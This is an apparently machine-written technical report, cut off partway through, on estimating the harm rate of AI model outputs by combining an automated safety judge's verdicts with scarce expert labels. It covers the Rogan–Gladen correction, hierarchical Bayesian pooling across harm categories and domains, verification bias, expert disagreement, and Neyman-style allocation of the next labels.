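# Choosing where the next expert labels go when an AI judge's accuracy is uncertain

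## How an AI judge and a few expert labels yield a harm rate

An AI judge is a language model that reads the outputs of another model and marks each one as harmful or harmless. Developers use judges because a model in wide use produces far more text than people can read. Judges make mistakes, so developers also pay experts to label a small share of the same outputs. An expert label is an expert's verdict on one output, and analysts usually treat it as the truth. The expert labels show how often the judge is wrong. Analysts combine them with the judge's verdicts on all the outputs to estimate the harm rate, which is the true share of outputs that are harmful.

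After experts label a pilot set of outputs, the next labels could go where they would most narrow the estimate of the overall harm rate, or to a kind of request on which the model may be failing badly without anyone having noticed. Either choice depends on a statistical model of the judge's errors and on how uncertain the harm rate remains in each part of the traffic.

### From flag rate to harm rate

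The outputs that a judge marks as harmful are its flagged outputs, and the rest are its passed outputs. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Some flags therefore fall on harmful outputs and some, by mistake, on harmless ones:

flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this equation for the harm rate gives

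harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, called Youden's index, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to harm. As it approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

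*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives real data from a search for security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a validation set of 200, it detected 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills (a sensitivity of 82.5%) and passed 129 of the 137 benign ones (a specificity of 94.2%). The corrected rate is (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1), or 26.5%.

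The correction barely changes the figure here, but only because vulnerable skills were so common. With these accuracies, misses and false alarms cancel when about 25% of items are bad. If the same classifier screened traffic in which 2% of items were bad, it would flag 7.3% of them, and more than three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how false alarms push the raw rate up when the true rate is low, and misses push it down when the true rate is high. Harm is usually rare, so a raw flag rate can easily overstate it, but the flag rate can also understate harm if the judge misses most of it and raises few false alarms.

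The correction also needs accurate inputs, and using only the best estimate of specificity hides how much the harm rate could vary. The validation set has only 137 benign skills, so the 95% interval for specificity runs from roughly 90% to 98%. With the same flag rate of 7.3%, a specificity of 98% implies a harm rate of 6.6%, while a specificity of 90% implies an impossible, negative harm rate.

More efficient methods exist for estimating a single overall harm rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's harm rate, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Estimating these two accuracies explicitly is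 still useful because they vary across the traffic, and a model can then describe how they vary.

### Why each cell needs its own accuracy

A cell is one combination of harm category and prompt domain, such as dangerous instructions in laboratory questions. Its traffic share is the fraction of all outputs under study that fall in that cell. Applying one correction to all traffic assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every cell. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments, lists this assumption among its limitations.

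The assumption looks doubtful for safety judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on responses to two groups of prompts. One group asked for advice or automated decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and the other concerned violence, crime and self-harm. The researchers translated each response into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. They could compute chance-corrected agreement in both groups for five judges, and all five gave more consistent safety verdicts on the violence group. Gemma, for instance, scored 0.75 there and 0.29 on regulated advice. The study had no expert labels, so it measured consistency and not accuracy, but a judge whose verdict on a response changes with the language must be wrong in at least one language.

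Overall figures can hide such differences. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety evaluators flagged similar shares of all responses (14%, 17% and 20%), but their results diverged by subcategory. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged responses about cyberattacks and financial crimes far less often than the others, and responses about chemical weapons and explosives more often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the bias that comes from reusing a judge's accuracy estimate in a setting where it doesn't hold. The task was marking exam answers as correct or incorrect, so the specific numbers don't apply to harm, but the bias arises in the same way. When the judge Mistral Large marked one model's answers, its Youden's index was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. Fiedler shows that the bias from reusing an accuracy estimate is proportional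 to one over Youden's index, so reuse is most dangerous where the judge is weakest.

There are rarely enough labels for the obvious remedy, which is to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately in every cell. Only harmful outputs can be used to estimate sensitivity, and they are scarce. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses 1,250 responses that people at Microsoft had labelled in four harm categories, and only 141 of the responses were harmful. A grader built on GPT-5 caught 48% of the harmful responses. Its false alarms were most common in the violence category and its misses in the sexual category, so its errors again differed between cells.

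The study's counts imply that only 18 of the 1,250 responses were harmful in the self-harm category. An estimate of the judge's sensitivity from 18 outputs has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Dividing those 18 among ten prompt domains would leave an average of fewer than two per domain. Finding enough harmful outputs would be even harder in ordinary traffic, because annotators wrote the study's prompts to cover all levels of severity. If 2% of outputs are harmful, an expert has to read about 900 randomly chosen outputs to find 18 harmful ones.

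### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one accuracy for all cells and a separate accuracy for each. The version used here comes from medicine. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. With a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an infection rate of 1.3%. But the specificity was estimated from 401 samples known to be negative, of which 399 tested negative. When Gelman and Carpenter treated specificity and sensitivity as uncertain, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%, so false positives could have produced almost all of the positive tests.

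The Santa Clara researchers later expanded their evidence to 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. The results varied too much between studies to fit a single accuracy, so Gelman and Carpenter gave each study its own sensitivity and specificity and modeled these as draws from a common distribution. For an AI judge, cells replace studies, and the model has four parts.

1. **The labelled outputs.** Suppose experts have labelled a random sample of a cell's outputs. The number of harmful outputs that the judge flagged follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, with the cell's sensitivity as the probability of success. The number of harmless outputs that it passed follows another, with the cell's specificity.

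2. **The link between cells.** The model converts each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. It then assumes that the logit sensitivities of all cells come from one normal distribution with a shared mean and a shared spread. The logit specificities have a mean and spread of their own. The data determine these four numbers along with everything else.

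3. **The unlabelled outputs.** In each cell the judge's total number of flags is also binomial. Its probability is the flag rate from the first equation above, with that cell's harm rate, sensitivity and specificity. The harm rates need a prior distribution, meaning a statement of what is plausible before the data come in. Gelman and Carpenter use a logistic regression for this, so that cells with features in common have related rates.

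4. **The posterior draws.** Software then produces several thousand draws from the posterior, the probability distribution of all the unknown quantities given the data. Each draw is one complete set of plausible values. Multiplying each cell's harm rate in a draw by its traffic share and adding up gives one plausible overall harm rate. The spread of that total across draws measures the uncertainty that remains.

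The weighted sum in the last step also comes from Gelman and Carpenter. They proposed it for 1,856 cells defined by sex, age, ethnicity and zip code, weighting each cell by its number of residents.

The second part of the model produces partial pooling, which means that each cell's estimate uses both its own labels and those from other cells. The fewer labels a cell has, the more its estimate depends on the others. As a rough example, suppose that sensitivity is typically 80% and that its spread across cells is 0.5 on the logit scale. In one cell, experts have found five harmful outputs, of which the judge flagged two. The raw estimate of 40% gets a weight of about 23%, and the pooled estimate is 73%. If the judge had flagged 40 of 100 harmful outputs, the raw estimate would get a weight of about 86%, and the pooled estimate would be 46%. Pooling steadies the estimates for cells with few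 labels, but it can mislead about a cell that really is unusual.

The shared spread determines how strongly the cells' estimates influence one another, and it is hard to estimate from a small number of cells. Gelman and Carpenter faced this problem when estimating test sensitivity from three studies. Under a weak prior on the spread, the 95% interval for the infection rate reached 16%, in a sample where 1.5% had tested positive. With the same data, a tighter prior, under which sensitivity varied only modestly between studies, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022), a code notebook revised in March 2026, includes an automatic check for this problem. The check perturbs the prior and the data in turn and compares how much the result changes. Under the weak prior, the estimated infection rate responded about eight times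 as strongly to the prior as to the data.

The same difficulty is likely to arise with an AI judge, because the judge's sensitivity is estimated from harmful outputs, which are scarce. The regression on harm rates also needs care, because weak priors on such a regression can bias the estimated prevalence, according to *When Bayes goes bad* (2026).

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI systems have used models of this family since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published two. The first, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), models the number of correct answers in each test domain as binomial, with the logits of the success rates drawn from a shared normal distribution. It was designed for evaluations so expensive that a domain may have fewer than 20 data points.

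One of their examples shows why traffic shares matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The overall estimate is midway between these two rates, whereas the plain average over all tasks is about 78%. The midpoint is a sensible summary of ability if both domains count equally. But a harm rate describes actual traffic, so calculating it requires the weighted sum from Gelman and Carpenter.

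HiBayES treats each recorded success or failure as correct. The Institute's other model, presented in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much harsher or more lenient each grader is. Human graders and AI graders form separate groups, and each grader's estimate draws on data from the rest of its group. An analyst can then assess the grader and the graded model in a single fit. The paper's examples use simulated scores from 1 to 10, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real judges behave.

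Other work models sensitivity and specificity directly. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) gives each automated judge its own sensitivity and specificity, and represents the human labels on an item as a Beta distribution built from the counts of positive and negative verdicts. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents Maven, a hierarchical Bayesian model that combines scarce expert labels with plentiful crowd labels. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses it to measure production models. Maven uses crowd workers instead of an AI judge, but the statistical problem is nearly the same.

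### An example with three cells

A small example makes it possible to follow the choice of labels by hand. The overall harm rate has two parts:

harm rate = flagged share × harm rate among flagged outputs + passed share × missed-harm rate

The missed-harm rate is the share of passed outputs that are harmful. The example assumes the harm rate among flagged outputs is known, as it would be if experts reviewed all of them. All the uncertainty is then about the passed outputs.

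Sensitivity still matters because it determines how much harm gets through. If 2% of outputs are harmful and specificity is 94.2%, the missed-harm rate is 0.4% for a judge with 82.5% sensitivity and 1.7% for one with 20% sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a sensitivity of about 20% on known patterns of failure in a production judge of customer transactions. A flag rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true harm rate, so that information has to come from expert labels on passed outputs.

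A Beta distribution describes what is known about each cell's missed-harm rate. In Beta(a, b), a can be read as the number of harmful labels and b as the number of harmless ones. The mean is a / (a + b), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. Each new label adds one to the matching count, so a harmless label turns Beta(2, 198) into Beta(2, 199). The counts include the prior's contribution, so they need not equal the number of outputs that experts have read. For example, starting from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), 18 harmless labels and no harmful ones give Beta(1, 19).

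| Cell | Share of passed outputs | Posterior for missed-harm rate | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | 0.80 | Beta(2, 198) | 1.0% | 0.70 points |
| B, medical advice | 0.18 | Beta(2, 78) | 2.5% | 1.73 points |
| C, laboratory questions | 0.02 | Beta(1, 19) | 5.0% | 4.76 points |

Most of the traffic is everyday chat, where the missed-harm rate is probably low and the evidence is fairly good. Laboratory questions account for one in fifty passed outputs, and very little is known about their missed-harm rate. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 17.6% for laboratory questions (cell C), compared with 0.1% to 2.8% for everyday chat (cell A).

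The overall missed-harm rate is the weighted sum of the three means:

0.80 × 1.0% + 0.18 × 2.5% + 0.02 × 5.0% = 1.35%

For independent quantities variances add, after multiplication by the square of each share. The standard deviation of the overall rate, in percentage points, is therefore

√[(0.80 × 0.70)² + (0.18 × 1.73)² + (0.02 × 4.76)²] ≈ 0.65

The example uses three independent Beta distributions instead of the full hierarchical model to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Because they are independent, a label on a medical answer changes only the estimate for cell B. In the full model, the cells share a mean and a spread, so the same label also shifts the estimates for chat and laboratory questions.

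## Finding the cells where the accuracy estimate is weak

The hierarchical model gives every cell a posterior for its harm rate and for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, even if no expert has read anything in that cell. Before assigning the next labels, an analyst needs to know which of these estimates are weak. An estimate can be weak in four ways, and more labels fix only two of them.

| Why the estimate is weak | How to recognise it | Do more labels in the cell help? |
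|---|---|---|
| The judge is often wrong there | Low estimated sensitivity or specificity | They measure the errors but don't improve the judge |
| The judge's accuracy is uncertain | Wide posterior interval for sensitivity or specificity | Yes |
| The estimate comes mostly from other cells | Few labels compared with the weight of the pooled prior | Yes |
| Experts disagree with one another | Conflicting verdicts on outputs that several experts have labelled | No, though a clearer definition of harm may help |

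Interval width alone can't distinguish these cases. If the interval is narrow around a sensitivity of 30%, the analyst knows that the judge is poor. But if a cell has five labels and a narrow interval, most of the information came from outside the cell.

### Cells where the judge is inaccurate

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show large differences in accuracy between domains. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models, which screen text for harm, on machine-written examples from eight domains. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity, 29% in code generation and less than 4% in two sets based on European regulations. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B ranged from 55% in code generation to 90% in cybersecurity. Many of the examples are users' requests or statements, so the gaps may differ for a judge that reads model outputs.

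Results were usually more alike within a domain than across domains. LlamaGuard 4 caught 55%, 58% and 60% of harmful examples in three kinds of social media. In one exception, WildGuard, another guard model, caught 73% of the examples based on the EU's AI Act and 90% of those based on its data protection law, although the benchmark puts both under general regulation. The pattern still supports pooling more strongly within a domain than across domains. An analyst can give each domain its own effect on the logit scale and let cells vary around it. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) similarly combines effects of age and sex when estimating error rates for small demographic groups.

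Accuracy can also vary widely within one domain. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct work by AI agents that handle patient records. Six judges caught, on average, 99% of the errors that changed a unit, but only 49% of those that misreported a value from the record. A majority vote of the six caught 35% of the misreported values, because most of the judges missed the same ones.

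More labels would have measured this blind spot more precisely but would not have removed it. Better evidence did improve the judges. When they could see the data that the record system had returned as well as the agent's commands, Ghafouri's main measure rose by 0.39. That measure is how much more often a judge flags a faulty piece of work than its correct original, which is the same as Youden's index. If a cell has a low Youden's index, the developer can improve the judge or estimate that cell's harm rate from expert labels alone.

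An analyst should check sensitivity and specificity separately, because when most outputs are harmless, overall accuracy can be high even if the judge misses many of the harmful ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety judges with reference labels on answers to Chinese questions. Several AI models produced the reference labels, and experts audited samples of them. For plainly worded questions, 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and risk category had a disagreement rate below 8%. But only about 39 of the 2,152 answers were harmful, so a judge that labeled every answer harmless would have disagreed with the reference on less than 2% of the answers. On questions reworded to hide their intent, the judges WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard had similar overall accuracy, 82% and 83%, but WildGuard caught 23% of the harmful answers and YuFeng-XGuard caught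 64%.

Comparing judges with one another is cheaper than paying experts, but it is an unreliable test of accuracy. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* was between 0.47 and 0.66, so at least some of them must have been wrong on many responses, but the agreement scores don't show which. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found some kinds of harmful request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. A single judge's consistency is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, gave identical safety verdicts on regulated advice in all six languages only because it gave every response the same verdict.

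### What labels on flagged and passed outputs reveal

If the problem is uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, more labels help, but they improve the estimate of specificity much faster than that of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide labels between truly positive and truly negative items. They start with a pilot of about ten items of each type, then calculate the split that gives the narrowest confidence interval. This requires selecting items by their true type, which an analyst can't do here because the experts' verdicts establish which outputs are harmful. The analyst can only choose how many flagged and how many passed outputs the experts read.

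The formula for the overall harm rate in the three-cell example already separates the harm caught, among flagged outputs, from the harm missed, among passed ones. The accuracy estimates need one more quantity:

false alarms = flagged share × (1 − harm rate among flagged outputs)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The judge has already classified every output, so we know what share it flagged and what share it passed. Expert labels on flagged outputs improve the estimates of harm caught and false alarms, and labels on passed outputs improve the estimate of harm missed.

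The judge in the earlier example has 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. In a cell where 2% of outputs are harmful, experts who label 100 of its flagged outputs will find about 22 harmful ones. If the judge misses few harmful outputs, those 100 labels are enough to place its specificity between about 93.6% and 94.8%.

Sensitivity takes many more labels to estimate because it depends on how many harmful outputs the judge passes. Only 0.38% of passed outputs are harmful, so an expert has to read about 265 of them to find one, and a batch of 100 will most likely contain none. If an expert labels 100 passed outputs and finds none harmful, a flat prior still leaves a 5% chance that more than 2.9% of passed outputs are harmful. At that rate, the judge's sensitivity would be only 38%. If the expert labels 300 and finds none harmful, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 64%.

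Even a large labelling effort can find only a few misses. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), people checked a judge's verdicts on 855 responses that an AI agent had given without access to its memory. They considered 83 unsafe, and the judge had missed four of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 95% (95% interval about 88% to 98%). The responses came from three settings, including a medical practice and a university registrar's office, so a separate estimate for each setting would depend on one or two misses.

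Labelling only the outputs that a screening judge flags avoids this slow search, but it doesn't measure the harm the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave people only flagged outputs, because almost all the others were plainly harmless. Of the 6,642 outputs they labelled, 1,437 were harmful, so 22% of the flags they checked were correct.

Labelling the two groups at different rates also biases the accuracy estimate if the analyst ignores the difference. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50.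 Of the 400 with normal results, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Counting only the people with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%.

Scaling each group up to its full size gives very different answers. If the biopsied people are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 normal ones belong to people with the disease, which gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. An analyst can safely make the same correction if they pick outputs at random within the flagged and passed groups.

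The corrected sensitivity still depends heavily on a few cases, because each of the five found among normal scans represents ten people. It would be 69% with three such cases and 49% with seven. According to the same simulation study, corrections of this kind are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

The hierarchical model also has to reflect how the analyst chose the outputs. The version described earlier assumes a random sample of all outputs in a cell. If the analyst instead fixes the number of flagged and passed outputs, the model should treat the number of harmful outputs in each group as binomial, with the harm rate among flagged outputs and the missed-harm rate as the respective probabilities. Bayes' rule gives both rates from the cell's harm rate, sensitivity and specificity, so partial pooling works as before.

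When harmful outputs are scarce, researchers can plant errors, as Ghafouri did. Because they know which items contain an error, they can quickly get a first estimate of the judge's sensitivity. But natural errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones, so researchers still need to check the estimate against labels from real traffic.

### Estimates that come mostly from other cells

In the worked example, the missed-harm rate for cell C (laboratory questions) has the posterior Beta(1, 19). Suppose the other cells imply a prior of Beta(1, 14), and experts have labelled only five passed outputs in cell C, all harmless. Then 15 of the posterior's 20 counts, or 75%, come from other cells.

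The prior makes a large difference to the chance that cell C's missed-harm rate is above 10%. For a Beta(1, b) distribution, the chance of a rate above x is (1 − x)^b:

with the pooled prior Beta(1, 14): 0.9^19 = 13.5%

with a flat prior Beta(1, 1): 0.9^6 = 53%

The evidence from cell C is the same in both cases. Before the experts read anything, this chance was already 23% under the pooled prior and 90% under the flat prior. A rule that allocates labels by this chance would therefore treat cell C very differently depending on the prior.

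The flat prior makes a missed-harm rate above 50% as likely as one below, so it isn't a neutral choice. The pooled prior is sensible if laboratory questions resemble the other cells. But if the judge misses harm unusually often on laboratory questions, the pooled prior makes that cell look safer than it is. This is called over-pooling, where the model pulls the estimate for an unusual cell too far towards the rest.

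Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analyse a stricter form of borrowing, in which the analyst fixes the judge's error rates in advance. If the fixed rates are slightly wrong, they cause a bias that more data does not remove. Fixing the rates also reduces the variance, which can outweigh the bias when there are few labels. With partial pooling, the bias shrinks as a cell gains labels, because other cells then have less influence on its estimate. Cells with few labels can still be biased, and four checks help to find them.

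The simplest check is the share of a cell's information that is borrowed from other cells, which is 75% for cell C. With the same prior, the share would be 7.5% for everyday chat and 19% for medical advice. The full model has no explicit prior counts, but an analyst can approximate them by refitting the model without the cell's labels. In the example, the refit would predict a missed-harm rate with a mean of 6.7% and a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. This matches a Beta(1, 14) distribution, so the other cells provide as much information as 15 labels.

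The same refit allows leave-one-cell-out prediction, which compares a cell's actual labels with a prediction made from the other cells. Cell C's five labels were all clean, which had a 74% chance under the Beta(1, 14) prior, so the cell passes the check. Two or more harmful outputs among the five would have been a warning, since the prior gives that only a 6% chance. But passing is weak evidence with so few labels, because five clean labels would still occur 33% of the time if the true missed-harm rate were 20%. The check is more informative across many cells. If far more than 5% fall outside their 95% prediction intervals, the model probably underestimates how much cells differ.

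A third check is to replace the normal distribution of cell accuracies with a heavier-tailed one, such as a Student t distribution, which gives very unusual cells more probability. In the earlier example, the judge flagged two of five harmful outputs in a cell, while sensitivity is typically 80% with a spread of 0.5 on the logit scale. The chance that sensitivity in that cell is below 50% is about 1.5% under the normal distribution and about 13% under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale. If the judge had flagged 40 of 100, the most probable sensitivity would be about 46% under the normal distribution and 42% under the t distribution. The heavier tails keep a serious blind spot plausible when the cell has few labels, and keep the estimate closer to the cell's own data when it has many.

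The last check is to vary the prior and see whether the conclusion changes. For cell C it does, since the chance of a rate above 10% is either 13.5% or 53%, depending on the prior. After 20 more clean labels, those figures would be 1.6% and 6.5%. More labels fix this kind of weakness because they make the conclusion depend much less on the prior.

### Disagreement between experts

When experts genuinely disagree on a question, more labels show more precisely how they divide but don't settle it. Detecting such disagreement requires at least two experts to label some of the same outputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses records of AI agents' actions that have one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one, and treats a record as ambiguous when the two labels differ. Another 200 records had only one human label each, so the researchers could not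 classify them as clear or ambiguous. They chose not to have an AI model rate ambiguity because they wanted the measure to be independent of the judges they were testing.

Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for the judge. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), three people labelled 500 responses. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.84, and the agreement between their majority verdict and the majority verdict of five AI judges was 0.82. The paper infers that most disagreements between judges and people come from ambiguity in the task. That is plausible, but similar overall scores don't prove that the judges disagreed with the people on the same responses that the people disagreed about among themselves.

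Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates uncertainty that labels can reduce from uncertainty that they can't. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide on an item. A regression on existing labels estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth, and the model then adds the real labels to it. Lail measures uncertainty about the next label by its entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. It has two parts:

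total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

The disagreement is irreducible because it would remain even if the analyst knew exactly how the experts divide. The expected information is the part of the uncertainty that more labels can reduce. For example, the next label is equally likely to go either way under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50), so total uncertainty is the same. But the standard deviation of the underlying rate is 29 percentage points under Beta(1, 1) and 5 under Beta(50, 50), so a new label is far more informative under Beta(1, 1).

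A cell's next label can be hard to predict because experts disagree about individual outputs, or because the cell mixes clearly harmful and clearly harmless outputs. Analysts can tell these cases apart only if the same outputs are labeled more than once. Without repeated labels, they might mistake a high harm rate for expert disagreement.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Up to ten actual rolls served as labels, and the die's true randomness stood in for expert disagreement. The method separated reducible from irreducible uncertainty fairly well. Its estimate of reducible uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. Its estimate of irreducible uncertainty had a correlation of 0.45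 with that randomness and −0.12 with the error.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten of these labels per pair and used different rules to choose the 10% of pairs that would receive more labels. Error is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual share of each answer, summed over the three answers and the chosen pairs.

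| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed | Advantage over total uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most reducible uncertainty | 15.0 | 6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 | 6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Largest expected gain from one label | 12.7 | 4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 | – |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |

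Ranking by total uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. Ranking by reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error, but this was an exploratory comparison. Lail's planned main comparison, which used the expected gain from one label, was inconclusive. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the best rule. According to the regression, the judge's predictions were almost equally trustworthy on every pair, worth about five labels each, so the pairs differed almost only in how many labels they already had. Safety judges vary much more between domains, which could give the full method an advantage, but Lail found no public dataset suitable for testing this.

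The judge's confidence was a poor indicator of its error in both experiments. When the judge had no information about a die, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When it was told only that the die was weighted, its confidence fell to 0.4, although its error was almost the same. With a detailed description, its error was close to zero, but its confidence was only 15. On ChaosNLI, its confidence averaged 90, while its error was almost three times what chance variation between two groups of 50 annotators would produce. The number of labels in each cell is a better starting point than the judge's confidence for deciding where experts should look next.

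## Choosing labels to narrow the overall harm rate

The variance rule aims for a precise estimate of the overall harm rate. It gives the next label to the cell where, on average, a label would most reduce the posterior variance of that rate. The size of the reduction depends on how uncertain the cell is and on its share of the traffic. In a pooled model, it also depends on how much the label reduces uncertainty about other cells.

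### The value of one label

Suppose a cell's missed-harm rate has the posterior Beta(a, b), with mean p = a / s, where s = a + b. The next label in the cell will be harmful with probability p. A harmful label raises the mean to (a + 1) / (s + 1), and a harmless one lowers it to a / (s + 1). These two values differ by 1 / (s + 1), so before the label arrives, the new mean has a variance of p(1 − p) / (s + 1)².

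The current posterior variance equals the average variance after the label plus the variance of the new mean. The average reduction is therefore exactly p(1 − p) / (s + 1)². As before, each cell's variance counts in the overall variance with the square of its share w:

expected reduction = w² p(1 − p) / (s + 1)²

In the three-cell example, w is the cell's share of passed outputs. The last two columns are in units of 10⁻⁷.

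| Cell | w² | Reduction in the cell's own variance | Reduction in the overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | 0.64 | 2.45 | 1.57 |
| B, medical advice | 0.0324 | 37.2 | 1.20 |
| C, laboratory questions | 0.0004 | 1,077 | 0.43 |

A label on a laboratory question reduces the variance of its own cell about 440 times as much as a chat label does. But the overall variance weights each cell by the square of its share, and the chat cell is 40 times as large, so its weight is 1,600 times as great. A chat label therefore reduces the overall variance more. The overall variance is about 422 in the same units, so any single label removes less than half a percent of it.

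These reductions are averages, and an individual label can make the estimate less certain. A harmful label in cell C would turn Beta(1, 19) into Beta(2, 19) and raise the standard deviation from 4.76 to 6.26 percentage points. A harmless label, which is 95% likely, would instead lower it to 4.54 points. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) describes the same behaviour for the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

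Each further label in the same cell is worth less. After n new labels, an average of s / (s + n) of the cell's variance remains. If the analyst plans a batch of 20 labels in advance, the twentieth label in cell A is worth 1.31 and the first label in B is worth 1.20, so all 20 go to A, everyday chat. In a longer plan, B would get its first label at number 30 and C at about number 240.

An analyst who recalculates after every label may switch slightly earlier. There is an 83% chance that the first 19 chat labels are all harmless. If they are, the estimated rate in cell A would fall, and the twentieth label would go to B by a very small margin.

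The differences behind these rankings are small. Putting all 20 labels into chat would lower the standard deviation of the overall missed-harm rate from 0.649 to 0.627 percentage points. Splitting them roughly in proportion to traffic, with 16 for chat and four for medical advice, would lower it to 0.628. Putting all 20 into laboratory questions would lower it only to 0.646.

### Neyman allocation and label costs

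The variance rule is a step-by-step version of Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys of a population divided into groups, or strata. For a fixed number of labels, the weighted average has the smallest variance when each stratum's number of labels is proportional to

w × √(p(1 − p))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single label. A stratum should get many labels if it is large or if its labels vary a lot.

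Neyman's targets for cells A, B and C are 71%, 25% and 4% of the labels. The posterior counts are 200, 80 and 20, or about 67%, 27% and 7% of the total. The next labels go to everyday chat (cell A) because it is the only cell below its target.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive the gain from one more label when the variance within each stratum is known. In this report's notation, that gain is w² p(1 − p) / (n(n + 1)) for a stratum with n labels. They also show that always choosing the stratum with the largest gain produces the best possible allocation at every budget. An analyst can therefore choose labels one at a time without planning ahead, as long as the strata are independent and the variances are known.

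If labels cost different amounts, the analyst divides each cell's expected reduction by the cost of a label there. Neyman's target becomes proportional to w√(p(1 − p)) / √cost, so a cell whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many. In the example, medical advice would rank above everyday chat only if a medical label cost less than about 77% of a chat label. Medical labels are more likely to cost more than chat labels, because they need a clinician. If they cost twice as much, the expected reduction per unit of cost would be 0.60 for medical advice and 1.57 for chat.

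### When a label in one cell informs the others

So far the cells have been independent, but in the hierarchical model a label in one cell also shifts the estimates for the others. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) studies how to find the best of several alternatives from noisy measurements. It uses correlated beliefs because each measurement then has a stronger effect.

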